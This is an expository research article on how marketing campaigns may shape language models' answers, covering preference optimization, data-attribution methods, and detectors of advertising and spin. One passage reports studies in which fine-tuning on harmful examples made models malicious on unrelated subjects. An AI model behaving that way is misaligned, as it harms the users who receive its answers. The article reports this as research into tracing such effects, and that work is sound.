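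Parikh found signs of this outside brands. When Olmo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5 percent in the base model to 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after preference optimization, while ketchup's fell from 72 to 6 percent. Among brands, preference optimization tended to favour those that were less obvious choices for the base model, though the correlations were weak (between −0.14 and −0.23). The base model's second choice matched the commonly picked brand in only two or three of the 26 categories, so preference optimization did not simply promote that second choice.

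Parikh suspects that judge models pass on their preferences. This is easiest to test in Tulu 3, because GPT-4o rated all the answers, which came from a pool of 22 models. In Olmo 3, a language model judged only half of the pairs. For the other half, the developers paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from a much smaller model and treated Qwen's answer as the better one.

Parikh used the categories in which GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the base Tulu model's favourite, and gave the model from each training stage a list containing both brands. Tulu moved 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand at preference optimization, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14. Parikh questioned a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that had rated the answers, so GPT-4o's favourites may have changed between releases.

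A bigger problem with the test is that models from different companies mostly recommend the same brands, so a move towards GPT-4o's favourite may be a move towards the brand that nearly every model recommends. When Parikh treated Qwen 3 32B as the teacher of the two Olmo models, their picks changed by −4 and +3 points, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. A stronger test would start from one fine-tuned model and run preference optimization twice, with judges that favour different brands.

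A commercial bias in an assistant therefore need not come directly from its pretraining text. It could reflect a general preference that happens to favour certain companies. Marketing could also have influenced the judge during its own training, then affected the new model through the judge's ratings. In that case, even a thorough search of the new model's corpus might not find the source. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

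### An experiment with ghostwritten papers

No published experiment appears to have trained models on a real company's ghostwritten papers and compared them with models trained on independent papers about the same claims. Wyeth's hormone campaign would be a good subject, because its files connect planned messages to published articles. Researchers would first have to remove those articles, and as many copies and paraphrases as they can find, from the background text. Otherwise the control models would learn the campaign's messages too. They could then train three versions of each model:

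- one with the ghostwritten papers
- one with independent papers on the same claims, matched by year, length and type
- one with medical papers on unrelated subjects

The difference between the first two versions would estimate the effect of the company's messages, and the difference between the last two would show how much any text about hormone therapy changes the answers. Both comparisons are needed because, in the state media experiment, even random Chinese web pages made a model more favourable to China.

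The first dose should include each paper once. At higher doses, the researchers could add as many copies and excerpts as a corpus search had found, along with the same amount of text in the other two versions. They should write down their predictions in advance. A model trained on the ghostwritten papers should be more likely to deny that progestins contribute to breast cancer, but it should not differ much on whether hormones protect bone, because independent papers also support that message.

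Researchers should then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, asking it direct and indirect questions after each stage. Using two different judges for preference optimization would show whether the choice of judge affects what remains of the message.

The computing time is manageable at a small scale. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four nodes of Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain a model with 1.3 billion weights. Training each of the three versions ten times on the same hardware would take about 270 hours, or 11 days, not including post-training.

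Whether ten runs are enough depends on how much the results vary. Suppose that the scores of identically trained models have a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two versions then has a standard error of

4 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.8 points,

and the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of five points. Detecting 2.5 points, close to what remained after fine-tuning in the largest brand models, would take about 40 runs of each version.

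A model with 1.3 billion weights may also be too weak to learn much from the argument of a journal article. Researchers could instead continue training a larger open model on the papers, which costs less than training one from scratch. But the papers would then come at the end of training, where text tends to have more influence, and the original model may already have learned the campaign's messages.

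## Linking an answer to the documents behind it

A training experiment measures the effect of texts that researchers have already chosen. An investigator who starts from a suspicious answer has to find the texts that influenced it among billions of pages, and can't retrain a model for every page. Data attribution estimates, without retraining, how much each training document contributed to an answer, usually with a formula called an influence function. The method works moderately well in controlled tests, but marketing campaigns are particularly hard to trace with it.

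### How an influence function works

The aim is to predict how a model's loss on an answer a would change if the model had never trained on a document z. For example, a might be "A chemical imbalance causes depression", given in response to a question about causes. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability, so z supported the answer if removing z would raise the loss.

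Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence – of What?*, derive the formula by giving z a small extra weight ε in training. With n documents and model weights θ, training then minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n removes the document entirely. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. (A gradient is a list with one number per model weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.) When ε changes, the model's weights have to move to keep the gradient at zero, and differentiating that condition shows how far:

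dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the document's gradient. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The inverse is needed because the same push moves the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only slightly where it is steep. Multiplying by ε = −1/n and by the gradient of the answer's loss, often called the query gradient, gives the final estimate:

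change in the answer's loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to 3, the average of the numbers 2, 2, 2 and 6. With the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, H equals 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the weight by −3/4, to 2.25, but retraining on the other three numbers gives 2. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the 6 counts in training to its complete removal.

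### Why the formula needs approximations

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, which makes it far too large to invert. Each document's gradient also has one entry for every weight in the model.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers usually stop training language models well before that. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which influence functions poorly predicted the effect of retraining such networks.

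Most practical methods use a random projection to shrink each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None; it compares the two gradients directly | Cheapest, but treats every direction as equally important |
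| TrackStar | A matrix of how the shrunken gradients vary together | Gives less weight to directions that dominate many texts, and scales all gradients to the same length |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs | Closest to the real curvature in theory, at a higher cost |
| TRAK | A matrix built from the candidate documents' gradients, using log-odds instead of the usual loss | Also multiplies each document's score by the model's average uncertainty about its words |

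A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 10¹² entries. K-FAC instead stores two matrices of a million entries each. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the data.

TRAK's score for a document d and a query q is

(1 − p̄) · φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ_d,

where φ_q and φ_d are the shrunken gradients, Φ collects those of all candidate documents, λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable, and p̄ is the average probability the model gives to the document's words.

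Another group of methods follows the training run step by step instead of examining only the finished model. Their formulas usually assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which carries momentum from one step to the next and rescales each weight's update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected the formulas for AdamW and compared their estimates with the true effect of an example, measured by repeating the run without that example at one step. At the highest learning rates they tested, the correction raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2. For the larger Llama 3.2 1B, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, so even a corrected formula can rank documents quite badly.

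The computation required also limits how much text an investigator can score. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran attribution on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors, but each run scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is more than 20 million times as large as that set of passages. In practice, the investigator has to search the corpus for candidate documents first and score only those.

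### Word search as the baseline

The usual baseline for these methods is BM25, which never looks at the model. For each word w in the query, it adds

idf(w) · f (k + 1) / (f + k (1 − b + b · length / average length)),

where f is how often the word occurs in the document, and idf(w) is large for words that few documents contain. With the common settings k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs ten times in a document of average length counts only about 2.2 times as much as a word that occurs once. A rare word such as "pseudoaddiction" therefore matters more than many repetitions of "pain".

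BM25 measures shared vocabulary, not whether a document caused the answer. But it runs in seconds on an ordinary processor, so an influence method that can't beat it at finding the responsible documents is hard to justify.

### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training text from which a model learned something. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained again from the same starting weights. If only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible, so a good method should rank them near the top.

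The facts were simple relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. They then scored the removed sentences together with five million others.

At most 35 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both entities for the model trained on openly licensed text, and at most 26 percent for the model trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored well because the method scales all gradients to the same length and so gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

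A retrieved sentence that mentions only one entity may still have influenced the answer. A model trained on many mentions of "Paris" may become more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. Similarly, the top results for an answer about serotonin might include many pages that mention serotonin but make no claim about depression. An investigator who looked only for pages stating the answer's claim could wrongly conclude that the method had failed. Blaming every high-scoring page, however, would mean accusing authors who never made the claim.

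Removing the obvious sentences also left much of the knowledge in place. The first model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts with enough support in the openly licensed collection. The retrained model lost 52 of these, so it retained about half of what the researchers had tried to remove. It could have inferred some answers from related facts or from how often names occur, and the search may have missed sentences that used alternative names. For the same reasons, a marketing message could survive the removal of every page that states it.

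The methods did better on some grammatical patterns than others. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the same pattern, but only 30 percent did for matching pronouns, such as "the boy hurt himself". BM25 found the pronoun sentences perfectly because they contain a small set of distinctive words. K-FAC was the most consistent influence method, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. The models were small and the researchers used one random seed, so results for a commercial-scale model could be better or worse.

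### One message in many documents

A campaign rarely relies on one document. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how attribution changes when many differently worded texts state the same fact. They added invented words to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on documents about fictional functions, each of which always returned one invented value, so the model could have learned these facts only from those documents.

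Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The researchers used between 1 and 50 documents for each of 50 facts. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall, the share of those documents that were among the N highest-scoring ones. The table shows recall averaged over several questions and training runs.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | TRAK with longer gradients | EK-FAC | BM25 |
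|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The share of documents TRAK found fell from nearly nine in ten to less than one in ten. Part of the loss came from compression, since a version that kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000 still found about half. Yet the models answered every test question correctly whenever a fact had at least five documents, even where TRAK found almost none of them.

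The number of training steps stayed roughly constant, so training used each document about 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. The total exposure to each fact hardly changed. Similarly, a company could pay for the same amount of text but spread it over more articles, which would make any single article harder to identify as a source.

Yu and colleagues also added one-line distractors that copied the test question's format and ended in the same answer but described a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero at every number of documents, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. Real corpora contain similar material, such as question-and-answer pages that share a user's wording but discuss another drug.

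BM25 still scored 0.96 with distractors, mainly because each function had a unique invented name. A search for "OxyContin" has a similar advantage, but a search for "chemical imbalance" does not.

### How confidence hides the evidence

Much of the failure came from the way the usual loss treats words that the model already predicts well. The loss for a word with probability p is −log p, and its gradient is −∇p / p. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)], whose gradient is −∇p / [p(1 − p)]. Dividing one by the other gives

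gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss.

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. For a word with a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, or 80 times as large. After training, the model gives high probabilities to the words it learned best, so the phrase that carries the message barely affects the usual score, which depends mostly on words with lower probabilities.

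The same factor explains why distractors caused TRAK to fail. The average of 1 − p was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the real documents, which the model had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. TRAK multiplies by this average, which gave the distractors a roughly 20- to 30-fold advantage before accounting for content.

Averaging over a whole document causes a further problem, since only a few words may carry the claim. In one example, a 100-word document has one word that matches the query strongly, with a log-odds score of 10 and a probability of 0.99. The other 99 words each have a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5. In an unrelated document, each of the 100 words has a score of 0.12 and a probability of 0.5. These invented numbers give the following results.

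| Scoring rule | Document with the claim | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, average of all words | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Log-odds, average of all words | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Log-odds, average of the ten highest words | 1.09 | 0.12 |

In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, simple gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings tested, the two changes together improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

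The two changes helped less when the answer required combining information. In a second task, the models learned invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to a particular queue. The best influence method reached an average recall of only 0.55 even with both changes.

The log-odds correction also worked on an existing set of real facts. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 8 percent with the original score and by 40 percent with the corrected one. For EK-FAC, log-odds and top-token scoring together increased the drop from 30 to 46 percent. This retraining test is stronger evidence than recall because it measures the documents' effect on the model.

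It is uncertain whether the correction would help as much with marketing text. The fine-tuned models were trained on the documents at least four times, whereas a page may occur only once in a pretraining corpus, so the model would predict its words with much less confidence. The correction is more likely to help with a slogan repeated on thousands of sites. The tests also used only single-token answers, while a slanted explanation of depression runs to several paragraphs.

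### Why the effect of a group is not a sum

Even perfect scores for individual documents could badly understate a campaign. Suppose that a model repeats a claim in the following percentage of its answers when the corpus contains m equally persuasive paraphrases of it:

20 + 60 · m / (m + 5).

The first few paraphrases of a claim make the model much more likely to repeat it, and later ones add little. With 50 paraphrases, the model repeats the claim in 74.5 percent of answers. The table shows what happens when an investigator removes some of them.

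| Paraphrases removed | Answers repeating the claim | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 0.1 |
| 25 | 70.0% | 4.5 |
| 45 | 50.0% | 24.5 |
| 50 | 20.0% | 54.5 |

The 50 individual effects add up to about 5 points, less than a tenth of the group's actual effect. A lawyer for the company could truthfully argue that removing any one article would have changed almost nothing. The curve is invented, but Churina and colleagues' experiments with false facts suggest that real models can behave similarly. Some of the models kept an answer until nearly all the text on the subject contradicted it.

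The example also shows the danger of an incomplete seed set. An investigator who found and removed only half of the paraphrases would see a drop of 4.5 points and might conclude that the campaign hardly mattered.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that most methods score a group by adding up its members' influences, which assumes that documents act independently. They add a term for every pair of documents, to account for overlap between them:

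influence of the group ≈ Σ I(i) + Σ J(i, j), with the second sum over all pairs.

Adding pair terms brings the estimate closer to the effect of removing a group and retraining. In the paraphrase example, they would raise the estimate from about 5 points to nearly 10, still far below 54.5. Pairs capture only part of the overlap when dozens of texts can substitute for one another.

A single score for a group can also hide differences within it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) examines such cases and warns that influence estimates are not definitive evidence about individual examples. Of the seven gabapentin articles that researchers matched to company sponsorship, three had neutral conclusions. Those three might move a model away from the marketing message while the other four move it closer, and a single score for all seven would hide both effects.

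### Attributing a framing instead of a sentence

Researchers normally use influence functions to explain why a model produced a particular string of words, but an investigator may care about an emphasis that can appear in many different sentences. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary books, then traced whole generated sentences to the training text. They found that style was harder to trace by vocabulary than facts were.

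The researchers' method briefly trains one copy of the model to make a generated sentence more likely and another copy to make it less likely, then ranks training passages by how differently the two copies predict them. To test the ranking, they gave the original model one more training step on the 20 highest-ranked passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed.

| Passages used for the extra training step | Wikipedia | Literary books |
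|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% | 42.8% |
| BM25's top 20 | 68.3% | 104.4% |
| The new method's top 20 | 76.7% | 470.7% |

BM25 did nearly as well as the new method on facts but much worse on style, which the researchers think depends on many passages. When they removed the top passages and retrained, the new method's selections again had the largest effect, but they tested only four sentences. Marketing slant is probably more like style than a single fact, because it also consists of recurring choices.

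Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a trait directly. Inside a language model, each layer turns a text into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers, a concept vector v, that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Multiplying v by the activations a(x) for a text x measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of this measurement:

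I_v(z) = ∇[vᵀ a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The rest of the formula is unchanged. (Papers differ on whether to put a minus sign in front, so an investigator should check which end of the ranking supports the trait.)

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned on an even mix of harmless examples and harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. This training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another model judge how "evil" its answers were. Concept Influence identified the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

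The advantage of Concept Influence was easiest to see in a reply about taking revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence pointed to text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which had more to do with the reply's malice. Similarly, for an answer about serotonin, ordinary influence functions might point to pharmacology textbooks instead of texts that present medication as the natural solution.

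A faster version skips the gradients and only measures how strongly each training text activates the concept vector. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful training examples looked very different from the test questions, for example when training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems had made a model malicious.

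### What a commercial concept vector would require

No published study appears to have built a concept vector for a commercial framing. To build one, an investigator would need pairs of texts that give the same facts about the same product, one with a promotional emphasis and one neutral. The simplest vector would be the average activation for the promotional texts minus the average for the neutral ones.

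Good pairs are hard to find. Paxil's advertising and prescribing information differ in vocabulary and length as well as emphasis, so the vector might only separate simple from technical language. Boutron's cancer abstracts with and without spin are closer in form, though some pairs also report different results. The investigator could write new pairs based on a company's planning documents, changing only the order of treatments, the causes mentioned or the space given to side effects.

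The vector should also work on products that were not used to build it. It should react only weakly to an independent researcher's enthusiasm for an effective treatment, since otherwise it measures praise in general. To test for a causal effect, the investigator can add the vector to the model's activations while the model answers a neutral question. If the vector captures the serotonin framing, the answer should shift towards brain chemistry and medication.

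Omissions may be the hardest kind of framing to capture, because a text that leaves out a drug's risks can look much like one that is simply about its benefits. A vector for general promotional emphasis would match promotional writing from any company. To trace one campaign, the investigator would need a vector specific to its framing, and would still have to compare the campaign's texts with other texts that share that framing.

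### Scoring a campaign in practice

The investigator should begin with two rival answers that differ only in the claim. For Wyeth's progestin message, these could be "Research has not shown that progestins contribute to breast cancer" and "Research has shown that progestins contribute to breast cancer". The score for each document z is the difference between its influence on the campaign's answer a and on the rival b:

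Δ(z) = I(z, a) − I(z, b).

Subtracting a document's score for one answer from its score for the other removes most of the influence that comes from merely discussing the subject. If a general page on hormone therapy scores 0.30 for the campaign's answer and 0.29 for the other, the difference is only 0.01. A ghostwritten paper that scores 0.25 and 0.10 has less influence on the campaign's answer, but its difference is 0.15. Sindlinger and colleagues found this contrast essential for two of their four grammatical patterns. For facts, it ranked documents much the same as scoring the correct answer alone.

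Next, the investigator compares each document in the seed set with its matched independent control. The two should be about the same length, because averaging over a whole document favours short texts, as happened with the one-line distractors. If commercial origin made no difference, the campaign's document would have the higher Δ in about half of the pairs. With 20 pairs, it would have the higher Δ in 16 or more by chance about 0.6 percent of the time. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, so papers based on the same draft should count as one.

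Inspecting only the highest-scoring documents works poorly. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* notes that the most influential examples often resemble one another. The top ten could therefore be ten versions of the same press release.

The investigator should choose the attribution method before seeing any scores. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate embedding models or shared words. Across 35 fine-tuned models, rankings from different types of method agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their preferred conclusion. Reporting an influence method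 alongside BM25 would at least show whether the result depends on the choice of method.

The formula assumes that the weights minimize the loss on the documents it scores, which is no longer even approximately true of a chatbot after post-training on other material. It makes more sense to score pretraining documents against the base model's answers and to analyse the preference data separately. Neither of the controlled tests traced an assistant's answer back through several training stages, so there is little evidence on how well this would work.

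Finally, the investigator has to retrain one model without the seed set or any copy or paraphrase that a search can find, and another without an equal amount of matched independent text. Each version should be trained several times with different random seeds, as in the experiment proposed for Wyeth's papers. If the seed set and its copies had high influence scores but removing them doesn't change the answer, either the scores were wrong or enough paraphrases remained to sustain the answer. A wider search and another round of retraining can help distinguish these explanations. If the two methods disagree, the retraining result should count for more because it measures the effect of removing the documents, which the influence function only estimates.

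### Influence, origin and intent

An influence score cannot show who paid for a text. If a ghostwriter and an independent researcher wrote identical articles, both would have the same gradient and therefore the same score for every answer, because the formula includes nothing about the author, the contract or the reason for writing. A company's papers could also score higher on average than matched ones because their prose is clearer or their conclusions are stronger, and independent authors can write that way too.

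The highest-scoring page may also be several steps removed from the campaign. If a model learned the glyphosate review's conclusion from Wikipedia, the Wikipedia article would get the high score, even though its editors had no commercial motive. A low score for the original paper would not rule out the company's influence, because the message might have reached the model through lecture notes or news stories.

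Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and lead to "unwarranted blame". The risk is greatest when an investigator names a single author. A high influence score can justify looking into that author's drafts, funding and correspondence. For the glyphosate review, the evidence of Monsanto's role comes from the company's emails, and an influence score could not replace them.

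## Recognizing persuasive text when no campaign is known

Lawsuits exposed the messages that Wyeth and Monsanto wanted to spread, but most campaigns leave no public record. An investigator with no seed set can still look for signs that someone wrote a text to sell something. The text may have the form of an advertisement, its conclusions may go beyond its evidence, or its provenance (who wrote, paid for or published it) may link it to a company.

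### Text that looks like advertising

In linguistics, a register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) studied the English part of HPLT v2, a public web corpus whose documents had been labelled by register using a classifier. About 421 billion tokens carried the label "informational persuasion", which covers advertisements and commercial sites. A document can have several labels or none, so the totals for different registers overlap and don't give each one's share of the corpus. For example, a clinic's page that explains depression and offers treatment might count as both description and persuasion.

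The researchers then trained models with 1.7 billion weights, each on a single register. The model trained on informational persuasion had one of the three lowest average scores across nine benchmarks, along with the models trained on machine translations and on lyrics and poems. All three did worse than random guessing on a set of hard science questions. These results give developers a reason to use fewer commercial pages. But because the benchmarks test common sense, reasoning and general knowledge, and none measures persuasion, the results don't show that such pages make a model repeat sales claims.

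Training on text labelled as opinion, which includes reviews and blogs, produced one of the better models. Adding it to a mixture of instructions and descriptions improved the average score considerably. But a paid review that reads like a customer's honest view would probably get the opinion label too. A developer who used these scores to choose which registers to train on might therefore remove advertisements but keep paid reviews.

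In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) assigned each page only one of 24 formats, so the percentages for all formats add up to 100. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, product pages made up 11.5 percent of the text, news from organizations 3.4 percent, and spam and short advertisements 2.2 percent. These categories are broad. Product pages include descriptions of university courses, and organizational news includes announcements by charities and government agencies as well as company press releases. A press release reprinted by a newspaper may count as a news article.

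The labels also contain errors. A large language model labelled sample pages, and a much smaller classifier learned to reproduce its labels. On pages whose format the large model was confident about, the two agreed 91.8 percent of the time overall and 80.5 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. The large model was not confident about roughly a fifth of the pages.

Some developers train a classifier to find advertisements. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which people followed a written guide to label pages as advertisements or not, and a small language model learned from their labels. This classifier and another that judged fluency together removed about half of the data that had passed the earlier filters. The paper does not report how much each classifier removed or how accurate the advertisement classifier was, so the figure can't be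 used to estimate how much of the web is advertising.

A filter that works on whole pages has to keep or discard a useful article together with any advertisement inside it. Filtering line by line avoids this, and Myntti and colleagues cite work in which a language model classified training documents that way. Such a filter could delete a line urging readers to order a supplement and keep the rest of the page. It would be much less useful against an article whose slant comes from what the writer left out, because there would be no promotional line to delete.

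### What quality filters keep

Most developers filter for general quality, which also removes a lot of advertising. Wettig and colleagues examined two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates how educational a page is, while DCLM's rates how similar it is to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Each filter selected about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 15 percent. Comparing each format's share before and after filtering gives a rough estimate of how much of it survived.

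| Format | Share of the corpus before filtering | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 3% | 10% |
| News from organizations | 3.4% | 11% | 3% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 54% | 27% |

The FineWeb-Edu quality filter kept academic writing at about ten times the rate of product pages, and the DCLM filter at about seven times. This makes such filters a poor way to remove marketing that is written as academic articles. A ghostwritten review has an abstract, references and a measured tone, like any other review, so a filter that discards Wyeth's product pages may well keep the article on progestins that the company planned and John Eden signed. If the filter treats that article like other academic writing, the article will make up a larger share of the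 training data after filtering than before.

That conclusion is an inference from the papers' format. The figures combine academic writing on every subject, so they don't show how these filters score biomedical papers, or whether ghostwritten papers score differently from independent ones. An investigator could check by running both filters on the Wyeth papers, their matched controls and the company's advertisements.

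### When advertisers change their style

A detector trained on obvious advertisements may also fail on subtle ones. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested this with advertisements inside chatbot answers in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained seven detectors on nearly 45,000 answers from AI search tools. Language models had inserted an advertisement into about 14,000 of them.

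The researchers then had language models write new versions of the 1,904 advertisements in the test set. An overt version promoted the product openly, and a covert one disguised the promotion as ordinary advice. Each version appealed either to emotion or to reason, for example with facts about price or battery life. The table shows recall (the share of advertisements a detector found) for four of the detectors. Newer models, such as GPT-5 mini, wrote the advertisements in the last three columns.

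| Detector | Original advertisements | Overt, emotional | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using the words in each sentence | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 99.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| ModernBERT, labelling every token | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

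The simplest detector in the table missed more than half of the covert advertisements. The best detector's performance hardly declined when the tone changed, because it had learned to mark which tokens named the product, which named the advertiser and which belonged to the rest of the advertisement.

That success may not extend to ghostwritten papers. The advertisements were short insertions about a particular product in otherwise ordinary text. In a ghostwritten review, the message can run through the whole argument without any mention of the company's brand. Most of the detectors did worst on the covert and rational style, which is probably the closest of the four to medical ghostwriting.

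### Why most flagged pages can be innocent

If persuasive documents are rare, even a detector with high recall can be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 documents are persuasive, and a detector finds 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the others. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 persuasive documents and wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 15 percent of the 5,850 flagged documents are persuasive.

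In general, if r is the share of documents that are persuasive, s the recall and f the false alarm rate, the persuasive share of the flagged documents is

r · s / [r · s + (1 − r) · f].

The random forest in the advertising test had almost exactly these error rates. It found 91.4 percent of the original advertisements, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 5.3 percent of the ordinary answers. Yet 88 percent of the answers it flagged contained an advertisement, because 31 percent of the test set did. If only 1 percent did, that figure would fall to about 15 percent, or below 8 percent for covert, rational advertisements from the newer models. The token-labelling version of ModernBERT raised false alarms on only about 0.2 percent of ordinary answers, so about 80 percent of its flags would still be correct if 1 percent of answers contained advertisements.

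The share of persuasive documents varies widely between collections. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* found spin in 35 of 66 reports of allergy and immunology trials with nonsignificant results. The table shows the results of applying the same hypothetical detector, with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate, to three collections.

| Collection | Persuasive share | Correct share of flags |
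|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical corpus | 1% | 15% |
| Web text, counting all product pages as persuasive | 11.5% | 70% |
| Allergy and immunology trials with nonsignificant results, counting spin | 53% | 95% |

If 1 percent of the 9.7 billion deduplicated documents in Olmo 3's pipeline were persuasive, a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about 480 million wrong flags. An investigator should therefore look first where persuasive text is common, and hand-check a random sample of flagged documents before reporting a total.

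A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags but only about 248 of the 4,950 wrong ones, so 77 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent. Heineking and colleagues found that detectors of a similar design tended to miss the same advertisements. Two classifiers that both respond to sales language will probably also share many false alarms, so combining a check on form with one on content or provenance makes more sense.

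### Comparing conclusions with the evidence

A paper can mislead without sounding promotional. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three groups of spin. Authors may leave out or reorder a trial's outcomes, draw conclusions that the results don't support, or extend the results to patients whom the trial did not study.

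The simplest way to look for spin is to ask a language model whether an abstract contains it. When Yun and colleagues tested this, medical training did not seem to help. Specialized biomedical models were right 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for general open models and 75 percent for commercial ones.

Another test gave better results. According to *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model found all the spin in a reference set of 60 abstracts and correctly cleared 91 percent of the abstracts without it. It then flagged 296 of 663 psychiatric abstracts, or 44.6 percent. If its error rates were the same there, the true share was

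(0.446 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.39,

and about 88 percent of the flags were correct. In a collection where only 1 percent of abstracts contained spin, the same model would be right about only one flag in ten.

The model flagged spin in 47.7 percent of the abstracts about medication and 45.0 percent of those about psychotherapy. Drug companies don't sell psychotherapy, so the similar rates suggest that much of this spin has nothing to do with drug marketing. Detecting exaggeration therefore isn't enough to identify a commercial motive.

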